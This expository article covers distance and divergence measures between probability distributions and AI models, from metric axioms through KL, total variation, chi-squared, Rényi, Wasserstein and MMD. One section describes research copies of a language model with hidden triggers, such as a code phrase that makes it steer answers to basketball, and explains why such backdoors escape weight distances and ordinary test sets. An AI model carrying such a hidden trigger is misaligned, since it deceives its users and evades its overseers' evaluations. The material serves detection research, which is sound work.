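# Distance and divergence measures between AI models, beliefs and values

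## What is being compared, and what counts as a distance

A distance measure turns the difference between two things into a single non-negative number. Statisticians have long used such numbers to compare probability distributions. AI researchers now apply them to trained models, the internal workings of those models, and formal descriptions of what a system or a person values. A developer who updates a model wants to know how much its behaviour has changed, and several common training methods penalise a model for differing from a reference version that people trust. Anyone who claims that a system's values are "close" to human values also needs to explain in what sense they are close.

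Many candidate measures exist, and they often disagree. The central question is therefore whether any of them is natural or whether each is just a choice made for some purpose.

### Beliefs, models, policies and rewards

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. It can represent a state of belief. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and a colleague who gives it 40% hold different distributions over tomorrow's weather. We can reasonably measure how far apart they are by the difference between their probabilities, which is 30 percentage points, or by the ratio, which is 1.75. Forecasts of 31% and 1% also differ by 30 points, but their ratio is 31, so this second pair is just as far apart as the first by difference and much further apart by ratio.

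A language model is the same kind of object with far more outcomes. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, defines it as a probability distribution over strings, where a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. In practice the symbols are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and the model produces them one at a time. The probability of a string is then a product, which *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) writes out: the probability of each token given the tokens before it, times the probability of stopping at the end. With a prompt $x$ held fixed, the same rule gives the probability of a continuation $y$:

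$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, y)\,\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For every prompt, a model has a probability distribution over answers, and the answer a user reads is one draw from it. For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, a full stop 0.9 after that, and ending there 0.5, the answer "Yes." has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. A model can therefore answer the same prompt differently on two tries, and its answer can also match a different model's.

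A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A robot's controller is a policy, and so is a language model if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A reward function scores each step of behaviour (+1 for a correct answer, say, and −5 for dangerous instructions), and researchers use it as a formal statement of what a system values. Different reward functions can favour the same policy. For instance, doubling every score doesn't change which behaviour is best.

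### The axioms of a metric, and two ways to relax them

Mathematicians reserve the word *metric* for a distance $d$ that meets four conditions for all $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,y) \ge 0$.
- $d(x,y) = 0$ exactly when $x$ and $y$ are the same thing.
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$, which is symmetry.
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality: a detour never shortens the trip.

Many measures meet these four conditions, and the conditions alone aren't enough to choose a good one. On a flat map, the straight-line distance is a metric, and so are the taxicab distance (blocks east plus blocks north) and the larger of the two coordinate gaps. For many purposes the choice among these three hardly matters, because each is at most a constant times any other. The taxicab distance, for example, is never more than twice the larger gap. Distances related in this way are *bilipschitz equivalent*. The "discrete"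 metric, which puts every two different points exactly 1 apart, also meets all four conditions, but it is useless to a traveller.

Many measures in AI research break at least one of the conditions, often for good reason. A *pseudometric* meets every condition for a metric except that different things may have distance zero. For example, if you compare functions only by their values at a single input, two functions that agree there have distance zero even if they differ elsewhere. You can always turn a pseudometric into a metric by treating things at distance zero from each other as one object, which is harmless if you meant to ignore their differences but dangerous otherwise.

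A *divergence* is a distance between probability distributions that is zero only when the distributions are equal, but it may be asymmetric and may break the triangle inequality. Squared distance, for example, breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose three coins land heads with probability 0, ½ and 1, and the distance between two coins is the sum of the squared differences in their probabilities of heads and tails. The fair coin is 0.5 from each of the others, but those two are 2 apart, which is more than 0.5 + 0.5. The best-known asymmetric divergence is KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a two-headed coin, it is infinite, because someone certain of heads will eventually see the fair coin land tails, which they had thought impossible. If the coins are swapped, it is $\log 2$, about 0.69, because someone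 who expects a fair coin is only mildly surprised each time the two-headed coin lands heads.

### A copy with one hidden difference

Suppose we fine-tune a copy of an assistant model A, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and call the result B. B answers like A on ordinary prompts but differently on one rare prompt. How far apart are A and B?

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 copies much like this, each with its own hidden topic. One copy of the open model Qwen3-8B works basketball into its answers if the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432" and otherwise behaves like a normal assistant. The team trained each copy on three kinds of prompt. With the right code, the training target was an answer full of references to the topic. With a wrong code or no code, the training loss was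 the KL divergence between the copy's output and the original's, and prompts with no code counted five times as much as either other kind. The copies were therefore trained directly to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. Training changed the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) through a "rank-1" update, which adds the product of one column and one row to each weight matrix. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, that takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

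The team then tested how well the topic stayed hidden. A second model read a copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions and guessed the topic, and a judge model scored the guess from 1 (little relation) to 5 (nearly identical). These guesses averaged 1.38, and asking the copy directly what topic it was trained on scored 1.21. An AI agent that could put 20 queries to the original and the copy side by side did worse than the 20-question method, but it did well once the researchers told it the code phrase.

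An add-on trained on 4,660 labelled weight changes worked without the phrase. When attached to a copy outside that training set, it made the copy describe its own change, and it scored 4.76. This is good evidence that the weights contain the difference, but much weaker evidence that a weight *distance* would flag it. The add-on produces a description, not a number, and Goel and colleagues report that an add-on trained for one of their two tasks was essentially useless on the other.

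It helps to idealise. Suppose the trigger is a single prompt that makes up one in a million of those that users send, that A and B have identical output distributions on every other prompt, and that their answers to the trigger never overlap. For a single prompt $x$, let $d(x)$ be the largest gap between the two models' probabilities of giving any particular kind of answer. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.) With $\mu(x)$ as the share of traffic that prompt $x$ makes up, there are two obvious ways to summarise:

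$$D_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \mu(x)\, d(x), \qquad D_{\text{max}} = \max_x d(x)$$

The average gap is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1, the largest possible value. The average never exceeds the maximum, and the maximum is at most the average divided by the traffic share of the prompt where the maximum occurs. This second bound helps with common prompts but is nearly useless for rare ones. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.001 on a one-in-a-million prompt, someone would have to show that the average is at most one billionth.

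Comparing weights gives yet another answer. We can write each model's weights as a list of numbers and measure the straight-line distance between the lists. This distance might be small for A and B. But if we renumber the neurons inside each hidden layer of A and move their connections with them, we get a third model, C, which computes exactly the same function as A even though its list of weights can be very different.

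| Compared with A | Weights | Average output | Worst-case output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: copy with a hidden trigger | near | 0.000001 | 1 |
| C: A with its neurons renumbered | far | 0 | 0 |

*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if a change of size $r$ in the weights never moves the output by more than $L \cdot r$ on any input, then the distance between the two functions is at most $L$ times the distance between the weights, whatever distribution of inputs one averages over. It also explains that the converse fails because renumbering neurons changes the weights but not the function. The bound is little help for model B, because the same $L$ has to cover the trigger prompt, where a small change in the weights took the output from one extreme to the other. $L$ must therefore be huge, which makes the bound too loose to be informative about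 any other prompt.

Experiments with real networks support this. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) compares copies of a network trained on the same data in different orders. It warns that the distance between two networks' weights need not have any relationship to how similarly they behave. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording computed both weight distance and function distance between points along a training run and found them "nontrivially related". They proposed limiting the change in the function directly.

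### The choices behind the number

Part of the disagreement in the table comes from comparing different objects. One can compare two networks' weights, their outputs or the activations inside them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey dozens of measures and conclude that one generally can't expect measures on activations to agree with measures on outputs. If two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but networks that behave alike may still have quite different activations.

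The inputs matter just as much. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) defines a distance $D(\theta_0, \theta_1, p_{\text{data}})$ that depends on two sets of weights, a distribution of inputs, and a separately chosen distance between outputs. Changing the inputs can therefore change the result even if both networks stay the same. Klabunde and colleagues caution that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy. If a test set lacks the trigger, the distance between A and B is exactly 0, whether we take the average or the maximum over the inputs, so a distance computed on a test set is at best a pseudometric on models.

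Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A trigger that occurs in one in a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from real traffic, but a service with a billion prompts a day would receive it about 1,000 times daily. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that when an event is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of size $n$ almost always contains none, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They add that rare inputs can stop being rare, especially if an attacker searches for them.

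One partial remedy, from Jones and colleagues, is to estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a bad answer, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the sample to the riskiest ones in a larger deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also distinguish the risk of the worst single query from the chance of at least one bad answer overall. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, even the worst query carries negligible risk, but the overall chance is about 63%.

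The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the unseen tail continues the pattern of the visible part. It probably fails when the trigger is a secret code phrase, at least if the copy was also trained to behave normally on wrong codes, because then there is no gradual rise in risk to extrapolate from.

A measure should ignore some differences. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so most measures on activations ignore it. But each output column stands for a particular class, so a measure that ignored column order would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each put 100% on a different class.

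Direction and purpose tend to go together, and Wu and Hilton provide a neat case. They needed to score an estimate $q$ of a very small true probability $p$. Under squared error, an estimate of $10^{-10}$ for a truth of $10^{-100}$ is almost perfect. This is the problem of the forecasters at 31% and 1% again, in a much more extreme form. They used the Itakura–Saito loss instead,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

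which depends only on the ratio and comes to about 206 here. Swap the two numbers, so that the estimate is far too low instead of far too high, and the loss is about $10^{90}$. Wu and Hilton chose it partly for its sensitivity to ratios, but the lopsidedness also suits safety work, where an underestimate of risk gives developers false confidence.

### What would make a measure natural

Even with this many choices open, some distance measures are much better justified than others.

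The best justification for a measure is a theorem showing that it is the only formula that meets a few conditions any sensible measure should meet. A plausible condition is the *data-processing inequality*, under which blurring or coarsening the outcomes never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Such a theorem is only as convincing as its conditions, and a condition can presuppose the formula it is meant to justify.

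A natural measure also shouldn't depend on arbitrary labels or units. Straight-line weight distance depends on labels, since it puts A far from C even though they differ only in how their neurons are numbered. The numerical gap between two reward functions depends on units. Restating every reward in cents instead of dollars multiplies the gap by 100 without changing what either function favours.

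Finally, the number should bound something we care about, as the per-prompt distance $d(x)$ does. If $d(x)$ is 0.01, then B is at most one percentage point more likely than A to give any kind of answer on that prompt, including harmful kinds that nobody has thought to test for. $D_{\text{avg}}$ gives the same guarantee for the overall rate of any behaviour across the traffic, and $D_{\text{max}}$ gives it for every prompt.

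But passing the last two tests doesn't settle which of these summaries to use. $D_{\text{max}}$ counts a difference on gibberish that nobody will ever type as much as one on a common medical question, and ordinary sampling can't establish that $D_{\text{max}}$ is small. $D_{\text{avg}}$ depends on the traffic, which shifts over time and which an attacker can choose. Between A and B, it is tiny for a million ordinary users but can be large for one person who knows the code.

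## Divergences between probability distributions

Total variation distance is one of many ways to compare two models' answers to a prompt, and the choice of measure can change which of two models counts as closer to a reference.

Suppose an assistant's answers to some prompt are either good, poor or catastrophic. The reference model has distribution $P$, and two different updates to it produce $Q_1$ and $Q_2$:

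| | Good | Poor | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| $Q_1$ | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| $Q_2$ | 0.70 | 0.289 | 0.011 |

$Q_1$ moves 10 percentage points of probability from good answers to poor ones. $Q_2$ moves only 1 point, from poor answers to catastrophes, but this makes catastrophes 11 times as common.

### Measures built from probability ratios

Most of the standard measures are *f-divergences*. To compute one, take the ratio $q/p$ for each outcome, apply a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and average the results using the reference probabilities:

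$$D_f(Q\|P) = \sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Convexity ensures that the result is never negative. The choice of $f$ sets how much weight large ratios get.

Total variation uses $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, which simplifies to half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i| = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The maximum is over every set $A$ of outcomes. $Q_1$ is 0.10 from $P$ and $Q_2$ is 0.01. These numbers give the best odds in a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between two models, shows you one answer, and asks which model wrote it. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, the best strategy is wrong with probability $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$. You would therefore be right 55% of the time when telling $Q_1$ from $P$, and 50.5% of the time for $Q_2$. (Some papers leave out the ½, so their total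 variation runs from 0 to 2.)

KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\ln t$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0.0226 for $Q_1$ and 0.0165 for $Q_2$. It can be interpreted as extra code length. An efficient code gives short codewords to common outcomes, so a code designed for $P$ makes messages longer than necessary when the data come from $Q$, by an average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\ln 2$ bits per outcome.

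KL divergence also measures evidence per sample. If the answers come from $Q$, each one adds $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ on average to the log odds in favour of $Q$. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 takes about 200 answers for $Q_1$ and about 280 for $Q_2$. The two updates are therefore almost equally easy to detect over a long run, even though most answers from $Q_2$ carry almost no evidence, because each catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of $Q_2$ by 11.

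Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with the halfway mixture $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)$$

It is symmetric. It never exceeds $\ln 2$, because $M$ gives every outcome at least half the probability that $P$ or $Q$ does. In the guessing game, it is the average information that one answer gives about the coin flip. The values here are 0.0055 and 0.0025.

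Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of square-rooted probabilities:

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ is an f-divergence with $f(t)=(\sqrt t-1)^2$. The Hellinger distance from $P$ is 0.105 for $Q_1$ and 0.074 for $Q_2$. It is especially useful for repeated samples because $1-\tfrac12H^2$ for $n$ independent draws equals its value for one draw raised to the power $n$. Total variation is always at least $\tfrac12H^2$, which gives a lower bound on the guesser's accuracy as the number of answers grows. After 1,000 answers, the total variation between $Q_2$ and $P$ is at least 0.93, and the guesser is right at least 96% of the time.

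Chi-squared divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$:

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)=\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

This gives 0.048 for $Q_1$ and 0.100 for $Q_2$, so now $Q_1$ is nearer. For any numerical score of answers, replacing $P$ with $Q$ changes the average score by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the score's standard deviation under $P$. For $Q_2$ that limit is 0.32 standard deviations, and the average changes by almost that much if catastrophes score 1 and everything else scores 0.

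Rényi divergence ties several of these together through a parameter $\alpha$, called its order:

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\,p_i^{1-\alpha}$$

As van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out, order ½ is a function of Hellinger distance, order 1 (as a limit) is KL divergence, and order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. The value never falls as the order rises. As the order goes to infinity, it becomes the *maximum log ratio*:

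$$D_\infty(Q\|P)=\ln\max_i\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The maximum log ratio here is 0.29 for $Q_1$ and 2.40, the logarithm of 11, for $Q_2$. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, no event is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. An algorithm meets differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's record never moves the distribution of its output by more than $\varepsilon$ on this measure. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) proves that the larger of the values in the two directions, $\max_i|\ln p_i-\ln q_i|$, is a metric.

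### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | $Q_1$ from $P$ | $Q_2$ from $P$ | Nearer to $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.01 | $Q_2$ |
| Hellinger | 0.105 | 0.074 | $Q_2$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0055 | 0.0025 | $Q_2$ |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ | 0.0226 | 0.0165 | $Q_2$ |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.047 | 0.096 | $Q_1$ |
| Chi-squared | 0.048 | 0.100 | $Q_1$ |
| Maximum log ratio | 0.29 | 2.40 | $Q_1$ |

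(Only numbers in the same row are comparable.)

The divergences differ in how much they count a large ratio on a rare outcome. The biggest change in $Q_2$ is a ratio of 11 on an outcome with weight 0.001, while the biggest change in $Q_1$ is a ratio of 1.33 on an outcome with weight 0.299. Under total variation, $f(11)$ is 5, so catastrophes contribute 0.005 to the distance of $Q_2$, a tenth of what poor answers contribute to the distance of $Q_1$. Under chi-squared, $f(11)$ is 100, and catastrophes contribute three times as much as poor answers.

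KL divergence is in between. This is easiest to see with $f(t)=t\ln t-t+1$, which gives the same total as $t\ln t$ but has no negative terms. Catastrophes then contribute 0.0164 and poor answers 0.0151, which are nearly equal. $Q_1$ is further away because its loss of good answers adds 0.0075. The maximum log ratio doesn't use the weights, so a ratio of 11 counts as much on a one-in-a-billion outcome as on a common one.

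Adjusting the order of the Rényi divergence moves between these attitudes. $Q_2$ is nearer at order 1 and $Q_1$ is nearer at order 2, with the ranking switching at an order of about 1.3. This value has no special mathematical significance, and slightly different probabilities would change it.

When every ratio is close to 1, any f-divergence with a smooth $f$ is roughly a constant times chi-squared. The constant is ½ for KL and ⅛ for Jensen–Shannon. For $Q_1$, these approximations give 0.024 and 0.0060, each within 10% of the true value. For $Q_2$, they are three and five times too large. So the measures tend to differ little, apart from scale, when relative changes are small, but they differ more when rare outcomes become much more common, and those outcomes are often the ones that matter for safety.

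Whether $Q_1$ or $Q_2$ is worse depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If the assistant receives this prompt 100,000 times, $Q_1$ produces 10,000 extra poor answers in place of good ones, and $Q_2$ produces 1,000 extra catastrophes in place of poor ones. $Q_2$ is worse if turning a poor answer into a catastrophe does more than ten times the harm of turning a good answer into a poor one. None of the seven measures accounts for how harmful each outcome is. Chi-squared puts $Q_2$ further from $P$ only because catastrophes are rare under $P$, and it would still be 0.100 if the rare outcome were a harmless turn of phrase.

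### The two directions of KL divergence

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ averages over answers from the updated model, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ over answers from the reference. *A Lower Bound on Arbitrary f-Divergences in Terms of the Total Variation* (2009) notes that replacing $f(t)$ with $t f(1/t)$ swaps the arguments, so both are f-divergences.

The direction of a divergence can matter as much as its formula. In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 0.0216 for $Q_1$ and 0.0078 for $Q_2$. The value for $Q_1$ is almost the same as under $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, but the value for $Q_2$ is less than half as large, because catastrophes now have a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.011. Swapping the arguments has a bigger effect on chi-squared, which becomes 0.042 for $Q_1$ and 0.009 for $Q_2$, so $Q_2$ is now nearer to $P$ than $Q_1$ is. The ranking under the one-sided maximum log ratio reverses in the same way.

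The two directions of KL differ most when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the other allows. Suppose catastrophes have probability 0.001 under the reference $P$, and an update removes them and scales up the other answers to give $Q$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001. (van Erven and Harremoës note that the Rényi divergence of $Q$ from $P$ has this same value at every order when $Q$ is $P$ restricted to some set of outcomes.) But $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite, even though the update strictly improves safety, because $P$ sometimes produces an answer that $Q$ never would.

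Now suppose an update makes 1% of answers show some behaviour that $P$ never shows, and leaves the rest in their old proportions. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite, while $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01.

So $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ heavily penalises additions, which suits someone who wants a model never to do what the reference wouldn't do. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ heavily penalises omissions, which suits someone who wants the model to keep the reference's full range. Training a language model in the usual way, by raising the probability it gives to human text, amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ with human writing as $P$. The penalty is therefore severe for giving almost no probability to something people do write, but about 0.01 nats for putting 1% of the model's probability on text that nobody would write.

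The two directions of KL divergence also give different fits when $Q$ can't match $P$ exactly. Suppose the outcomes are numbers, $P$ is clustered tightly around 0 and 10, and $Q$ has to be a single bell curve. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ gives a wide curve centred on 5, where $P$ has almost no probability. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ gives a narrow curve over only one of the clusters.

### Coarser outcomes and independent parts

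Every f-divergence and every Rényi divergence obeys the data-processing inequality, so merging categories, adding noise or replacing outputs with a judge model's verdicts never increases the divergence.

Suppose we record only whether an answer was catastrophic. $Q_1$ then becomes identical to $P$, so all its distances from $P$ fall to zero. $Q_2$ keeps 0.0164 of its 0.0165 nats of KL divergence. Coarsening in this way separates the part of a divergence that concerns catastrophes from the part that doesn't. It also gives a lower bound from a crude test. If a judge model flags 1.1% of one model's answers and 0.1% of the other's, the KL divergence between the full answers is at least 0.0164 nats, however complicated those answers are.

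The sum of squared differences, for example, fails this test. For the distributions (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), the sum is 1. Merging the first two outcomes and the last two gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum rises to 2, so the distributions look further apart even though merging discarded information.

Rényi divergences, including KL, are also *additive*: if the outcome consists of independent parts, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences of the parts. (Conversely, *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) proves that every additive divergence obeying the data-processing inequality is a weighted mixture of Rényi divergences.) KL divergence has a stronger property, the chain rule, which works even when the parts depend on one another. For an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it gives

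$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence between the two models over a whole answer is the sum of the KL divergences between their predictions for each next token, averaged over text sampled from $Q$. An average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

### What a KL value guarantees

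KL divergence is convenient to calculate, but total variation is often what people care about. *Pinsker's inequality* and the *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* connect them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}}$$

Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality both hold for KL divergence in either direction, since total variation is symmetric. Pinsker's is tighter when KL divergence is small. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, it limits total variation to 0.10, whereas Bretagnolle–Huber limits it to 0.14. Above about 1.6 nats, Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL divergence reaches 2, because total variation can never exceed 1.

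The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always guarantees some overlap between the distributions, but perhaps too little to be useful. For the 1,000-token answer with a KL divergence of 10 nats, it shows that total variation is at most 0.99998. From that bound alone, a developer can't rule out that the two models give almost completely different answers.

In the three-outcome example, Pinsker's limit for $Q_1$ is 0.106, close to the true value of 0.10. For $Q_2$ it is 0.091, nine times the true value, because almost all of the KL divergence comes from a large ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for an unlikely outcome.

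A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse is false. For example, if $Q$ shows a behaviour one time in a million and $P$ never does, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite even though the total variation distance can be as low as 0.000001.

### Taking the similarity of outcomes into account

Suppose one model always answers "The meeting is at 3", a second always answers "The meeting is at three", and a third always answers "The meeting is cancelled". Every f-divergence puts each pair of models equally far apart. For each pair, total variation is 1, Jensen–Shannon is $\ln 2$ and KL is infinite, because the two models never give the same answer and these formulas use only the probabilities of the answers, not their meanings.

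*Integral probability metrics* can do better. They take a set $\mathcal{F}$ of numerical scores for outcomes and report the largest difference that any of those scores makes:

$$\gamma_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\big|$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every score between 0 and 1, the result is total variation. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that, up to a constant factor, total variation is the only non-trivial measure that is both an integral probability metric and an f-divergence. The paper also shows that each integral probability metric reflects how well a classifier could separate the two distributions using only a score from $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only scores that change gradually, the classifier cannot treat near-identical outcomes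 as opposites.

The *Wasserstein distance* does this with a metric $\rho$ on the outcomes themselves. It treats probability as earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other, where moving an amount $m$ from $x$ to $y$ costs $m\,\rho(x,y)$:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\,\rho(x,y)$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over plans that start from $P$ and end at $Q$. Equivalently, $W$ is the integral probability metric for all scores that change by at most $\rho(x,y)$ between any $x$ and $y$.

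The Wasserstein distance can account for the harm of a catastrophe. If good, poor and catastrophic answers have harm scores of 0, 1 and 100, and $\rho$ is the difference in harm between two answers, then $Q_1$ is 0.10 from $P$, because 10 percentage points of probability move a distance of 1. $Q_2$ is 0.99 from $P$, because 1 percentage point moves a distance of 99. The average harm can't change by more than the Wasserstein distance, and here it rises by exactly that much. If every pair of different outcomes were 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance would equal total variation, and $Q_2$ would be nearer to $P$ than $Q_1$ is.

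The result is only as good as $\rho$. Someone had to decide that a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a poor answer, and for free-form text someone would have to define a distance between any two possible answers, which is hard. But $\rho$ at least makes the judgement explicit, whereas chi-squared uses an outcome's rarity under $P$ as a proxy for its importance.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a similarity score $k(x,y)$, called a kernel, instead of a distance. With $x,x'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$, it is

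$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

MMD is large when answers from the same model resemble each other more than answers from different models do. If the kernel doesn't depend on some feature of the answers, MMD may not reflect differences in that feature. For example, if the kernel compares only the lengths of answers, MMD is zero between any two models with the same distribution of lengths, so it is only a pseudometric.

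The main advantage of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is that it's easy to estimate from samples, by averaging over pairs. Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe f-divergences as notoriously difficult to estimate from samples alone. For example, two samples of 1,000 essays will probably have no essay in common even if the same model wrote them all, so estimating total variation by counting how often each essay appears would give 1. MMD with a sensible kernel would still reflect the similarity between the essays.

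### Bregman divergences

With the simplest possible kernel, 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the sum of squared differences between probabilities. This squared distance belongs to another family, the *Bregman divergences*. Each comes from a strictly convex function $F$ and measures how far $F$ rises above its tangent:

$$B_F(q,p)=F(q)-F(p)-\nabla F(p)\cdot(q-p)$$

Bregman divergences are natural for scoring forecasts. When the truth is uncertain, the number or distribution with the lowest expected divergence from it is always the average of the possible truths. Forecasters therefore can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Taking $F$ as the sum of squares gives squared error, $\sum p\ln p$ gives KL divergence, and $-\ln p$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used for very small probabilities.

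Most Bregman divergences are asymmetric, none satisfies the triangle inequality, and many violate the data-processing inequality, as squared distance did when we merged outcomes. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Measures* that KL divergence is the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence.

### The properties side by side

| Measure | Symmetric | Metric | Finite when one distribution rules out an outcome | Data-processing inequality | Additive over independent parts | Uses similarity of outcomes |
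|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | yes | yes | yes, at most 1 | yes | no | no |
| KL | no | no | not always | yes | yes | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | yes | its square root is | yes, at most $\ln 2$ | yes | no | no |
| Hellinger | yes | yes | yes, at most $\sqrt2$ | yes | no, but $1-\tfrac12H^2$ multiplies | no |
| Chi-squared | no | no | not always | yes | no, but $1+\chi^2$ multiplies | no |
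| Rényi, finite order | only at order ½ | no | below order 1, if there is some overlap | yes | yes | no |
| Maximum log ratio | no | in its two-sided form | not always | yes | yes | no |
| Wasserstein | yes | yes | yes, if distances between outcomes are bounded | only if processing never stretches distances | if distances add across parts | yes |
| MMD | yes | for suitable kernels | yes, for bounded kernels | not in general | not in general | yes |

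For KL, chi-squared and the maximum log ratio, whether the value is finite depends on the direction.

No measure has every property in the table, because some of them are incompatible. For example, an additive measure can't have an upper limit, because a hundred independent copies of the same comparison must give a hundred times the value. A bounded score therefore can't be used to add up evidence sample by sample.

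A measure that fully obeys the data-processing inequality can't take into account how similar outcomes are. Swapping the labels "poor" and "catastrophic" in both distributions is a kind of processing, so it can't increase the distance. Swapping them back can't increase it either, so the distance must stay the same. This rules out treating a shift towards catastrophe as worse than an equally large shift towards a harmless outcome, even though the inequality sounds like a minimal requirement.

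## Theorems that single out one measure of difference between beliefs

The data-processing inequality rules out many formulas but leaves infinitely many others, including every f-divergence. Mathematicians have found several sets of further requirements that each leave only one measure, but the sets don't all lead to the same one.

### Chentsov's theorem and the Fisher metric

Suppose someone's probabilities for $n$ outcomes are $p_1,\dots,p_n$, all above zero, and these probabilities change by small amounts $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ that add up to zero. A *Riemannian metric* is a rule for the length of such a step. The squared length is a combination of squares and products of the $\delta_i$, with coefficients that can depend on $p$, much as the length of a degree of longitude depends on latitude. Adding up the lengths of the steps along a path gives the path's length, and the length of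 the shortest path between two distributions is a metric in the ordinary sense.

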